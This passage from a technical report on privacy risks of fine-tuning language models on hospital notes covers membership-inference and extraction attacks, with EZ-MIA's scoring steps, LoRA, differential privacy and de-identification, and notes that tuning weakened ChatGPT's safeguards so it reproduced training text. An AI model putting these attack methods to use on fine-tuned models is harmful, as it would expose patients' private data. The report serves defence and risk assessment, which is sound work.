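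The low rates for correct names may partly reflect the task, because the names were in the prompts and not in the answers that the models learned to write. Fine-tuning commonly computes the loss on the answer alone (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025, *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*). The hospital group's answers are the discharge notes themselves, so the model would learn to write any name, date or phone number in them. The group's case is therefore closer to the Enron test.

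Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of how often the model produced it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. This seems to conflict with the Enron results because the two teams counted different things. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated whole emails, so the same words always came before the same number, but a doctor's name may appear in hundreds of summaries with different words before it each time. For the hospital, the main danger is probably text that doctors copy from one note to the next, since a patient with six notes may have the same paragraph of medical history in all of them.

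### Membership inference and the access it needs

Membership inference requires more than extraction does. The attacker must already have the candidate text, which limits the attack to people such as a former employee, an insurer or someone who has stolen other files. Most of the accurate methods also need the tuned model's probability for each token of that text, and the base model's for comparison.

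Anyone who has the weights can compute these probabilities, including every user of the keyboard app if the model runs on the phone. Lu and colleagues list Gemini and Grok among the hosted services that also expose token probabilities. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, can return them for the text in a prompt. A client that doesn't need this feature should turn it off.

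Some attacks need only the model's text output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that tests whether a candidate text was in the training data by looking for overlapping wording in the model's output. On several benchmarks, it did about as well as methods with access to the model's internals, though it worked less well on GPT-4o than on earlier OpenAI models. The experiments tested for the models' original training data, so they don't show how well the method would detect a client's fine-tuning data.

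### How the EZ-MIA score works

The simplest form of membership inference flags any text that the model predicts well. This produces many false alarms because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A discharge note made up of stock phrases will have a low loss whether or not it was in the training file.

EZ-MIA, the attack that Ilić and colleagues published in January 2026, avoids much of this problem by looking only at the places where the tuned model guesses wrong ("EZ" stands for "error zone"). It has five steps:

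1. Run the candidate text through the tuned model and the base model, and record the probability that each gives to every actual token.
2. Keep only the positions where the tuned model's top guess is not the actual token.
3. At each of these positions, compute δ = ln p(tuned) − ln p(base). A positive δ means that tuning made the actual token more likely.
4. Add up the positive values to get P, and add up the sizes of the negative values to get N.
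5. Compute EZ = P/N, and flag the text if the result is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a note has three such positions. Tuning raised the actual token's probability from 0.02 to 0.06 at the first and from 0.10 to 0.15 at the second, and lowered it from 0.08 to 0.04 at the third. The values of δ are 1.10, 0.41 and −0.69, so P is about 1.50, N is 0.69, and the score, P/N, is about 2.2. Because the score is a ratio, a text full of rare words, where all the changes are large, doesn't automatically score higher than a plain one.

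A model's mistakes can show traces of its training data because training pushes up the right token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and training leaves little trace. If p is 0.05, the push is 0.95. A text in the training data gets this push directly, even if it isn't enough to make the right token the top guess. The model's predictions on other texts change only through what it learned from its training examples.

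Ilić and colleagues compared how fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model changed its predictions on training texts and on other texts. Where the model had predicted the wrong token, fine-tuning moved the right one up its ranking 69% of the time for training texts and 52% for others. Where the model had predicted the right token, the figures were 32% and 28%.

They then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, using 10,000 training passages and 10,000 others. These are the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

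| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA cut detection for every model, but the reduction shrank as model size increased, from 55-fold for the smallest model to about sixfold for the largest.

Two other attacks use the same kind of access. Chen and colleagues slide a short window along the text and count how often the tuned model predicts the words inside it better than the base model does. Across 11 datasets, this found 14.6% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. Lu and colleagues put similar examples in the prompt and measure how much they help the model predict the candidate text. The examples help less if the model has already trained on that text. On a set of online conversations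 between patients and doctors, this method had an AUC of 0.942.

### How far LoRA protects the data

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (June 2025), Wang and Li reported results that seem to contradict the Enron test. They tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 samples from each model, and checked the samples with a detector for copied and paraphrased passages. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies of each paper, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the samples. With LoRA, it found almost none, regardless of model size or number of copies.

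The two studies differ mainly in their prompts. Wang and Li prompted the model with only a start-of-text token, while Al Sahili and colleagues used the words that came just before a phone number. A model can give a number a probability close to 1 after those words and still have almost no chance of generating the words themselves from a start token alone. Even if it gave each of the first 50 tokens of an email a probability of 0.8, it would produce that opening only about once in 70,000 attempts, so a thousand samples would almost certainly miss it.

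The two teams also looked for different things. Wang and Li searched for passages that resembled a training document. Their test would probably miss an invented email that contained one real phone number, although that would be a serious leak. They acknowledge that stronger extraction attacks might recover more.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (February 2026) supports this explanation. It describes a targeted attack on models trained to link names to identity numbers. After 20 training passes with LoRA, the models had memorised the pairs about as well as they did without LoRA.

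LoRA can also be set up in different ways. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran a simple membership attack on models tuned with Wikipedia text. With LoRA, the AUC was 0.49 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, no better than guessing, and 0.79 for Llama-2 7B. But Hou and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier words the model attends to. Al Sahili and colleagues applied it to those and five other kinds of matrix, and recovered a third of the phone numbers that appeared only once in the training data from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

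The choice of matrices may explain part of this gap. In experiments with Llama-2 on reports of drug side effects, Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found that the value and output matrices, which carry forward the content of earlier words, contributed more to memorisation than the query and key matrices. A higher rank also increased memorisation, but the effect levelled off. A client should therefore ask its provider what rank it uses, which matrices it adapts and how many passes it makes over the data, because knowing only that the provider uses LoRA gives little indication of the risk.

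Measured leakage also depends on the type of attack. When Ilić and colleagues tested LoRA models trained on Enron emails, the membership test EZ-MIA identified only 1.8% to 3.4% of the training passages at a 1% false positive rate. It identified 46.4% for one 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical abstracts. The phone-number test shows why the low Enron figures are not enough to establish that a model is safe. A model can complete a phone number from a training passage even when a membership test rarely detects that such passages were in the training data, so a client that runs only a membership test could miss the most important leak.

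LoRA is still the better choice where it performs well enough. It made membership inference much harder in every direct comparison by Ilić and colleagues. Some of that benefit may come from the model learning less, since full fine-tuning also got the best scores on the writing task in Wang and Li's tests. But LoRA doesn't limit how much the model can learn about one patient. Setting such a limit requires a method like differential privacy.

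Prompt tuning leaked even less in the tests by Hou and colleagues. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short series of numbers placed before each input. On Wikipedia text, Llama-2 7B predicted new passages slightly better with prompt tuning than with LoRA, and the attack's AUC was 0.48. Hou and colleagues warn that the method has trouble teaching a model something really new, and they didn't test extraction.

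### What a flagged record proves

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but what a flag proves also depends on how many of the attacker's candidates were in the training data to begin with. If that share is π, the true positive rate is T and the false positive rate is F, the chance that a flagged record is a real member is:

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In the LoRA result for Llama-2, the attack flags 17.6% of members (T) and 1% of non-members (F). If a former employee uses it to test 1,000 old notes, 100 of which were in the training file, it flags about 18 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so a flagged note is a member 66% of the time. If someone tests 100,000 notes from hospitals across the country, and again only 100 were in the file, the attack still flags about 18 members but also flags 999 other notes, so a flagged note is a member less than 2% of the time.

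Full fine-tuning raises the two figures to about 92% and 9%. Even if an attack finds 99% of members, a positive result is weak evidence when members are very rare. This protects patients from someone searching at random, but not from someone with a good reason to suspect that a particular person is in the training data.

These figures are for single notes, and the hospital's average patient has six. An attacker who had all six could require at least two flags before drawing a conclusion. If the flags were independent, this would catch 29% of the patients in the training data and wrongly flag only about 0.15% of the others. In the one-in-a-thousand case, the chance that a flagged patient was in the training data would rise from under 2% to about 16%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a patient's notes resemble one another, so false alarms would tend to occur together. Still,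 testing one note at a time can underestimate the risk to the patient.

### What remains unproved about large hosted models

The phone-number test used models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Szep and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion, and Ilić and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. A hospital that buys hosted fine-tuning may use a much larger model, and the evidence on how model size affects the risk is mixed.

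Larger base models reproduce more of their training data verbatim. Al Sahili and colleagues gave a series of base models the first half of passages that had appeared once in their training data. The share that the models completed exactly rose from 19.8% with 125 million parameters to 70.6% with 6 billion, although the benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract. In the XSum test, membership inference after LoRA was also easier on larger models. With the discharge summaries, however, tuning didn't consistently increase the number of names revealed by models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

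The text that researchers have extracted from large hosted models after tuning them came from the models' original training data. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to output pieces of New York Times articles that OpenAI had trained it on. Tuning had weakened the safeguards that normally keep the model from reproducing its training text. The experiment shows that a large hosted model can memorize long passages and output them after tuning, but not how much of a client's own file it would output. It also means that if the hospital's tuned model outputs a stranger's details, they may have come from the original training data.

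Another reason for caution is that the Enron attack started from the exact text before each number, which most outsiders wouldn't have. But discharge notes are more predictable than emails. If every note starts with the same headings followed by the patient's name and date of birth, an attacker who knows the hospital's template and a patient's name already has most of the prompt. These experiments don't show how often that would be enough.

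A hosted service may also make attacks harder by hiding token probabilities, limiting the number of queries or filtering the output. These measures don't change the weights, so they wouldn't help if someone copied the adapter. The hospital can measure the risk for its own model only by attacking it, for example by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data and later trying to extract them.

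## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change what a computation releases. The limit applies to every possible attack on the released model, including those not yet invented. Testing a tuned model with particular attacks shows only how well those attacks work, so it can't rule out a better one later. Providing this guarantee requires the training program to compute its updates differently, which usually makes the model perform somewhat worse.

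### What epsilon and delta mean

Suppose the hospital could train on its full file, D, or on D′, the same file with one record removed. Training involves random choices, so either file could produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure and S any set of models it might produce. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair of files and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

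and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) states the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε is stronger. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the e^ε limit fails.

The formula translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag the record. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

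true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The table applies this limit to an attack with a 1% false positive rate, treating δ as negligible. The same limit means that evidence from the model can multiply the odds that a record was in the training file by at most e^ε. The last column shows how sure a former employee could become after starting with a 10% suspicion that the record was there.

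| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 69% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful cap | 99.7% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives a cap of 2,981%, which doesn't limit the probability because it is above 100%. Swapping D and D′ gives a cap of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

Delta needs to be very small, because a procedure that published each patient's notes with probability δ would satisfy the definition at any ε. With 8,000 patients and a δ of 1/8,000, it would expose one patient on average. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that practitioners usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people. A common choice is 10⁻⁵, at which the same procedure would expose an average of 0.08 patients at the hospital.

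No later computation can weaken a DP guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The hospital can compress the adapter, copy it or answer a million queries with it without revealing more about the training notes than ε allows. However, the privacy losses from separate releases add up. Five models trained on the same notes at ε = 1 can reach a total of ε = 5, and trial runs count towards the total if their results influence the final model.

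DP doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions that would be possible without a given patient's data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with coffee orders. In the hospital's case, a model may learn that most patients on apixaban have an irregular heartbeat. Anyone who knows that a neighbour takes the drug can then guess the diagnosis, whether or not the neighbour's notes were in the file.

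### How DP-SGD trains a model

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a batch of examples and doesn't limit how much any one of them contributes. DP-SGD limits each contribution and then hides it in noise:

1. **Draw a random batch.** Each note enters the batch with probability p, independently of the others.
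2. **Compute one gradient per note.** Call it g.
3. **Clip it.** If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C: g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the sum, and divide by the expected batch size B. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
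5. **Update the weights** with the result, as in ordinary training.
6. **Account for the privacy spent.** A program called an accountant calculates the ε used so far from σ, p, δ and the number of steps. Training stops when it reaches the chosen limit.

This lets the model learn the hospital's format without learning much about any one patient. After step 4, a single note can push the weights by at most C/B in any direction. The noise in that direction has a typical size of σC/B, so with σ = 1, the push from an address that appears in only one note is no larger than the typical noise. If 500 notes in the batch all use the same headings, their pushes in the direction of those headings can add up to 500C/B, far more than the noise.

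Many ordinary fine-tuning programs also have a gradient clipping setting, but turning it on doesn't provide DP. It usually shortens the combined gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't limit what one note contributes.

### Why large batches and small adapters help

Because step 4 divides the noise by the batch size, a larger batch gives a less noisy average. This gain is partly offset because a larger batch also makes each note more likely to be included, so more noise is needed for the same ε.

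Suppose the hospital trains for 100 steps on one note from each of its 8,000 patients, with about 800 notes in a batch, so that each note is used about ten times. By a standard approximation, σ = 2 gives an ε of a little over 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the noise in the average is 2C/800, or 0.0025C. With batches of 80 and 1,000 steps, each note is still used about ten times, and the hospital could lower σ to about 0.9 for a similar ε. But the noise in the average would be about 0.011C, more than four times as much. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) goes further, saying that the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models depends on very large batches.

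Having more people in the data also reduces the noise needed. The keyboard maker has data from 100,000 phones, so with the same batch size, each person is in fewer batches. It can therefore reach the same ε with less noise than the hospital.

The number of trained weights matters because DP-SGD adds noise to each one. The length of the noise grows with the square root of that number, while the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C. In each step of the 800-note example, the 16.8-million-weight adapter described earlier would receive noise about 10C long. Training all 2.1 billion weights in the same matrices would raise that to about 116C. Learning is still possible because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the useful part of the gradient tends to keep pointing the same way. But more noise does more damage to what the model already knew.

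Storing separate gradients also takes memory. At two bytes per number, 800 gradients need about 27 gigabytes for that adapter and about 3.4 terabytes for the full matrices. To save memory, a program can process the batch in small groups or use ghost clipping, which finds the length of each gradient without building it.

For one token in a simple layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal coming back from the output, so its length is the product of their lengths. Longer texts need a sum over pairs of positions, but the principle is the same. As *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) explains, the program then scales each example's loss by its clipping factor and computes the batch's gradient in the normal way. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that these shortcuts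 usually assume the length can be worked out separately for each group of weights. This fails for models that use the same weights in two places, as many do for reading and predicting tokens. LoRA avoids the problem if it isn't applied to those shared weights.

Much of this recipe dates from 2022, when Li and colleagues published ghost clipping for language models and Yu and colleagues combined DP with LoRA. They showed that DP fine-tuning could work, but their models are now several generations old, so their scores shouldn't guide a choice today.

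### One note or one patient

The definition compares two files that differ by one record, but it doesn't specify what counts as a record. If a record is one discharge note, the result is record-level DP, also called example-level DP. If a record is everything from one patient, it is person-level DP, which researchers usually call user-level DP. A statement such as "ε = 1" could refer to either level.

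The difference is large when people have several records. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the simplest conversion. If each person has at most k records, a record-level guarantee of (ε, δ) becomes a person-level guarantee of

(kε, δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

For a patient with ten notes, ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 10 per patient, which sets no useful limit on an attack. The δ grows by a factor of about 12,800, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.13. Even the average patient, with six notes, has an ε of 6.

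This conversion works for any DP method, so it overstates the privacy loss of DP-SGD. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh et al., 2024) derives the exact person-level guarantee for DP-SGD. With δ fixed, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of records per person under this analysis, but exponentially under generic conversions. A hospital that wants person-level DP should therefore use the paper's accounting method instead of the simple formula.

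Charles and colleagues compared two ways of training with person-level DP. Example-level sampling keeps a limited number of records from each person, draws from those records at random, clips each record's gradient and adds enough noise to mask a person's whole contribution. User-level sampling draws people at random, averages the gradients of several of each person's records and clips each person's average. With user-level sampling, the hospital's batch would contain 800 patients instead of 800 notes.

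They tested both on a 350-million-parameter model, using posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and news articles from the CC-News collection. User-level sampling usually gave better results, especially with a large computing budget. Ganesh and Charles (2025) later summarised the work in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* and reported that both methods beat the model without fine-tuning. The original paper found user-level sampling clearly better under strong privacy, but the summary lists strong privacy as a case where it could do worse, at least on CC-News.

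Both methods need a limit on how many records each person contributes. Raising the limit keeps more data but requires more noise to hide the people with the most records. For example-level sampling, Ganesh and Charles recommend the median number of records per person. For user-level sampling, they calculate the noise each limit would require and choose the limit that requires the least. Either rule avoids training several models to find the best limit, which would cost money and weaken privacy.

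The Enron emails show why a limit on emails per sender is necessary. In the version that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two emails, but one had 5,049. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model with LoRA and protected each sender as a unit. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With a limit of ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without DP, 28.5 at ε = 8, 31.5 at ε = 3 and 35.2 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, a limit of five emails gave a lower perplexity (34.3) than a limit of two or ten.

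DP raised perplexity much less on BookSum, a set of book summaries where each book was the protected unit, from 25.6 without DP to 27.3 at ε = 1. But the model had less to learn from fine-tuning on BookSum, so these figures don't show that DP will raise perplexity only slightly whenever a hospital has long documents.

Person-level DP protects the person whose records the program groups together, but it may not protect other people who appear in those records. If a doctor's name is in the notes of 600 patients, the model can learn it just as it learns a heading, despite the patient-level guarantee. The keyboard maker has a similar problem if 50 people in a group chat type the same secret. Grouping records by patient also fails if one patient has two record numbers, so the hospital needs to merge duplicate identities first.

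### What attacks find after DP training

Models trained at ε = 8 can leak much less than models trained without DP, even though the guarantee permits nearly perfect membership inference. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows every other training record, sees every noisy update and targets the most exposed record. A real attacker usually has only the finished model, and most notes don't produce a gradient of the maximum length at every step. Even at ε = 8, clipping and noise disrupt the repeated updates that make a model memorise a phone number.

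Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 10,000 news items with and without DP. Without DP, a membership attack reached an AUC of 0.978 after full fine-tuning. With DP, the AUC fell to about 0.58 for full fine-tuning, LoRA and two methods that train only short prefixes or prompts.

Another test added many copies of a sentence containing an invented secret code to the training data, where they made up 0.25% of the examples. Without DP, the model could output the code after either full fine-tuning or LoRA. With DP, the model favored the right code over other candidates much less, even at ε = 50. The guarantee covered single examples, but the code appeared in dozens, so it had practically no formal protection. The improvement came from how DP-SGD affected this model in practice, so a hospital can't assume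 that another secret would be equally safe.

Lowering ε further made little difference to the membership attack. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a similar plateau across ε values of 0.5, 2 and 8, and cites a separate study of LoRA that found the same. Du and colleagues suggest that current attacks may be too weak to exploit the remaining leakage, in which case the plateau does not show that ε = 8 protects data as well as ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, an attack's theoretical maximum accuracy when half the candidates are members is 73%, well above what current attacks achieve. A hospital's notes will still be sensitive when better attacks arrive, and at ε = 8 the guarantee puts almost no limit on how accurate those attacks could be.

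There is evidence that ε = 8 can leave substantial leakage. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, tuned on German Wikipedia text at ε = 8. The attack's AUC was 0.77 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning, far above the 0.58 in the GPT-2 test. The model, data and attack all differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the results show that a client shouldn't assume a reassuring result from someone else's model applies to its own.

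Attackers can still extract personal details from some models trained with differential privacy (DP). *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Du, Liu and colleagues, cites experiments by Lukas and colleagues in which DP made such attacks less effective but didn't stop them completely.

### What DP costs in quality and computing

The loss of quality varies widely between models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports several utility scores for three small open-weight models. These are the results for the score that fell the most:

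| Model | Without DP | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.977 | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.950 | 0.680 | 0.697 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.946 | 0.442 | – | – |

At the same ε, one model lost about an eighth of its score and another lost more than half. For the Gemma models, switching from no DP to ε = 8 lowered scores far more than going from ε = 8 to ε = 3. If the hospital has already accepted the loss from DP, it may be able to get a much stronger guarantee with little further loss.

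Changing which weights to train can recover some of the loss. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, a paper from May 2026, start from a trade-off. Training fewer layers of the model reduces the damage from noise, but it also leaves the model less room to learn. Their method chooses the layers in three stages:

1. A commercial model writes a pool of generic texts from prompts such as "write a movie review", without seeing any private data. Each private example then votes for the text it most resembles. The program adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular texts and labels them by a noisy majority vote. This uses 0.3 of the total ε.
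2. The program tries training different sets of layers on these texts. At each update, it adds the most harmful noise of the size that DP training would produce. It keeps the set of layers that performs best anyway. This stage never touches the private data, so it costs no further privacy.
3. The program trains the chosen layers, 15 by default, on the private examples with DP.

Sha and colleagues tested this on two older models with about 350 million parameters each, using 1,024 training examples and a δ of 10⁻⁵. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks: judging sentiment (two tasks), detecting paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

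| Model | DP method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | All weights | 73.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large | LoRA | 71.3% | 74.9% | 76.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DP-SelFT | 74.5% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DP-SelFT with LoRA | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| OPT-350M | All weights | 59.9% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| OPT-350M | LoRA | 56.2% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| OPT-350M | DP-SelFT | 60.3% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
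| OPT-350M | DP-SelFT with LoRA | 56.4% | 59.5% | 61.4% |

The gains are modest, and they depended on choosing the layers under harmful noise. On the sentence-reasoning task with RoBERTa-Large at ε = 1, DP-SelFT reached 77.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 67.0% when Sha and colleagues chose the layers by training without noise, and 67.1% when they used ordinary random noise. The hospital would also have to adapt the method, because it protects single examples. A patient with ten notes would have ten votes in the first stage and ten chances to influence the third.

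These results also show that small adapters don't always do better. On OPT-350M, LoRA did worse than training all the weights at every ε, despite receiving far less noise. Du and colleagues likewise found that full fine-tuning gave the best balance of quality and privacy on GPT-2, but LoRA did better in the Pythia tests. A client can't tell from the number of trained weights which method will work better, so it should try both if its budget allows.

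The adapter's setup may matter more. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compares ordinary LoRA under DP with a newer method, using Qwen and Llama models of up to 4 billion parameters. One test, E2E, involves turning a list of facts into sentences, which resembles drafting a note from a chart. On that test, the newer method scored higher on all five quality measures for all five models, though its lead was small on the largest Qwen model. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) describes an even smaller adapter, with about 65,600 trained weights. It predicted text better than LoRA on the Enron emails and a standard set of news text at every ε tested.

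DP fine-tuning takes a manageable amount of computing for small models. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff*, each run took about 24 hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Finding good settings may take more computing than the final run, because the clipping limit, batch size and learning rate interact. Charles and colleagues acknowledge that researchers commonly choose the clipping limit by testing it on the private data, even though this step isn't private. The hospital should do its trial runs on public or invented notes, or include every run in the total ε.

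Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and from public data, so the hospital can't use it to predict how much worse its drafts would be with DP training. It can instead choose a patient-level ε first, train at that level, and have clinicians compare the drafts with those from an untuned model given a good prompt. If the DP-trained model's drafts are no better, the hospital gains nothing by tuning.

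### How to judge a stated guarantee

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025) as Special Publication 800-226. NIST intends the guidelines to help organisations assess vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody can be re-identified.

The 2023 draft describes an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, but the draft warns that values near 20 don't always give meaningful privacy. It also explains that ε means little without the unit of protection. Two systems with the same ε and δ aren't comparable if one protects each note and the other protects each patient.

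A client can turn this into questions for whoever does the training:

- What are ε and δ, and is δ well below one divided by the number of people?
- Does the guarantee cover one record or one person, and how many records may each person contribute?
- Does ε include trial runs, earlier models and anything else released from the same data?
- Does the program draw its batches in the way the accountant assumes?
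- Which software did the training, and has anyone outside the company checked it?
- Who can read the original records?

Privacy guarantees are usually calculated on the assumption that each record enters each batch independently at random. Many training programs instead shuffle the file and cut it into equal batches, which is faster but can give weaker privacy than the calculated guarantee. Charles and colleagues used shuffled batches in their experiments. They consider this reasonable for comparing methods, but warn against it when reporting a guarantee for sensitive data.

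A useful statement of the privacy guarantee would be something like "ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per patient, with at most ten notes each, including all trial runs". The guarantee would cover every checkpoint from that run as well as the finished adapter, because DP-SGD adds noise before each update. It wouldn't cover the text that the base model learned from before tuning, or the charts that clinicians later enter as prompts. Testers can estimate ε by attacking the model, which helps catch errors in the software.

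For the hospital, ε = 1 per patient is a sensible starting point, and ε = 3 may be defensible if the drafts are otherwise unusable. At ε = 8, the hospital would be relying on measured attack results rather than the privacy guarantee, and should say so in its risk assessment.

### Who adds the noise

DP doesn't keep client data private from the provider. If the provider runs DP-SGD, it still computes an exact gradient from each note before adding noise. DP limits what users of the model and thieves who steal the adapter can infer about individual notes, but it doesn't limit what the provider's staff or anyone who steals the training file can learn. The NIST draft states that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee.

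The client also has to trust that the provider added the noise. A finished adapter doesn't come with proof of how the provider trained it, and a programming error could leave out the clipping or noise. The contract should therefore specify the settings in the previous list and require the provider to hand over the training logs and the privacy accountant's result.

A client can run DP-SGD on a hosted service only if the provider offers it as an option or gives the client's own program enough control to implement it. A built-in option must include a way to mark which records belong to the same patient. Otherwise, the client's program must be able to clip each note's or patient's gradient before combining it with others, and to add noise before the weights change. A service that lets clients set only the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate does not give them enough control.

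Tinker looks closer to what is needed because the client runs its own training program. But the client may be able to request a gradient without being able to clip it. The client should ask Thinking Machines Lab, or any other provider, to confirm in writing that its service supports both clipping gradients and adding noise to them. Even if it does, the provider could see the gradients without noise.

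Open-source software for training with DP is easy to get. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented JAX Privacy, a library that Google used to train its VaultGemma model with DP. The talk covered tuning other Gemma models with the library and deploying them in the cloud. JAX Privacy is not a hosted DP service, so the client or a contractor has to run it and choose the settings. Du and colleagues used another open-source library, fastDP, which works with LoRA.

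If the hospital runs such a library on its own machines with an open-weight model, it can limit how much the model reveals about the notes without sending them to a provider. The keyboard maker could have many phones each add a little noise, so that no central computer has to receive an exact update. A client that still wants hosted fine-tuning can use DP to generate synthetic text on its own machines and upload only that text.

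## Removing identifiers or uploading synthetic text

A client can also remove identifying details from its records before uploading them, or upload synthetic records generated from them instead. Either way, the provider doesn't receive the original text, and the tuned model can't learn details that aren't in its training file. Both methods can therefore limit leaks both to the provider and through the model, though how well depends on what is left in the text. Neither protects the real charts that clinicians later send as prompts.

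Take this invented discharge note:

> Margaret Ellison, 71, of 14 Alder Street, record number 4471902, came to Northgate Hospital on 3 March with a fast, irregular heartbeat, two days after leading the town's handbell choir at her sister's wedding. Dr Osei started apixaban and discharged her on 7 March. Her daughter Ruth (555-0142) will collect the tablets from Kiln Lane Pharmacy.

### Removing identifiers from the note

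The hospital would take four steps, all on its own machines:

1. Find the identifiers. This note has ten: three people's names, an address, a record number, a hospital, two dates, a phone number and a pharmacy. Simple patterns catch most phone and record numbers, and a program can search each note for the names and numbers already in that patient's record. Relatives and places usually need a trained model.
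2. Replace them consistently. Margaret Ellison becomes Joan Harper in both the chart and the note, because a mismatch would teach the model to make up names. Both dates move forward by 77 days, to 19 May and 23 May, so the stay still lasts four days.
3. Remove duplicates. The hospital drops notes that mostly repeat an earlier one for the same patient. The model then has fewer chances to memorise the repeated text, including any identifier that step 1 missed.
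4. Check a sample by hand. If reviewers read 300 random notes and find no missed identifiers, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its notes contain one. Out of 50,000, that could still be almost 500 notes.

Realistic substitutes work better than placeholders such as "[NAME]". If the detector misses "Ruth", a reader can't easily tell that it is the one real name among several invented ones. Placeholders would also teach the model to write "[NAME]" in its drafts. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a language model recovered 1.53% of the original values from messages with placeholders and none from messages with substitutes, although the trial covered only 100 queries.

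### How many identifiers detectors miss

Researchers measure a detector by its recall, the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that were identifiers. Recall varies widely between tools and between kinds of text, as the table below shows. The results for nursing notes and discharge summaries come from *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026), and those for children's cancer notes come from *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026). For business documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports the share of documents containing a US Social Security number in which each tool missed it.

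| Text | Detector | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | DeidSharp, most thorough setting | 1.1% |
| Nursing notes | Stanford/Penn model | 3.9% |
| Discharge summaries | DeidSharp, most thorough setting | 4.7% |
| Discharge summaries | Stanford/Penn model | 26.2% |
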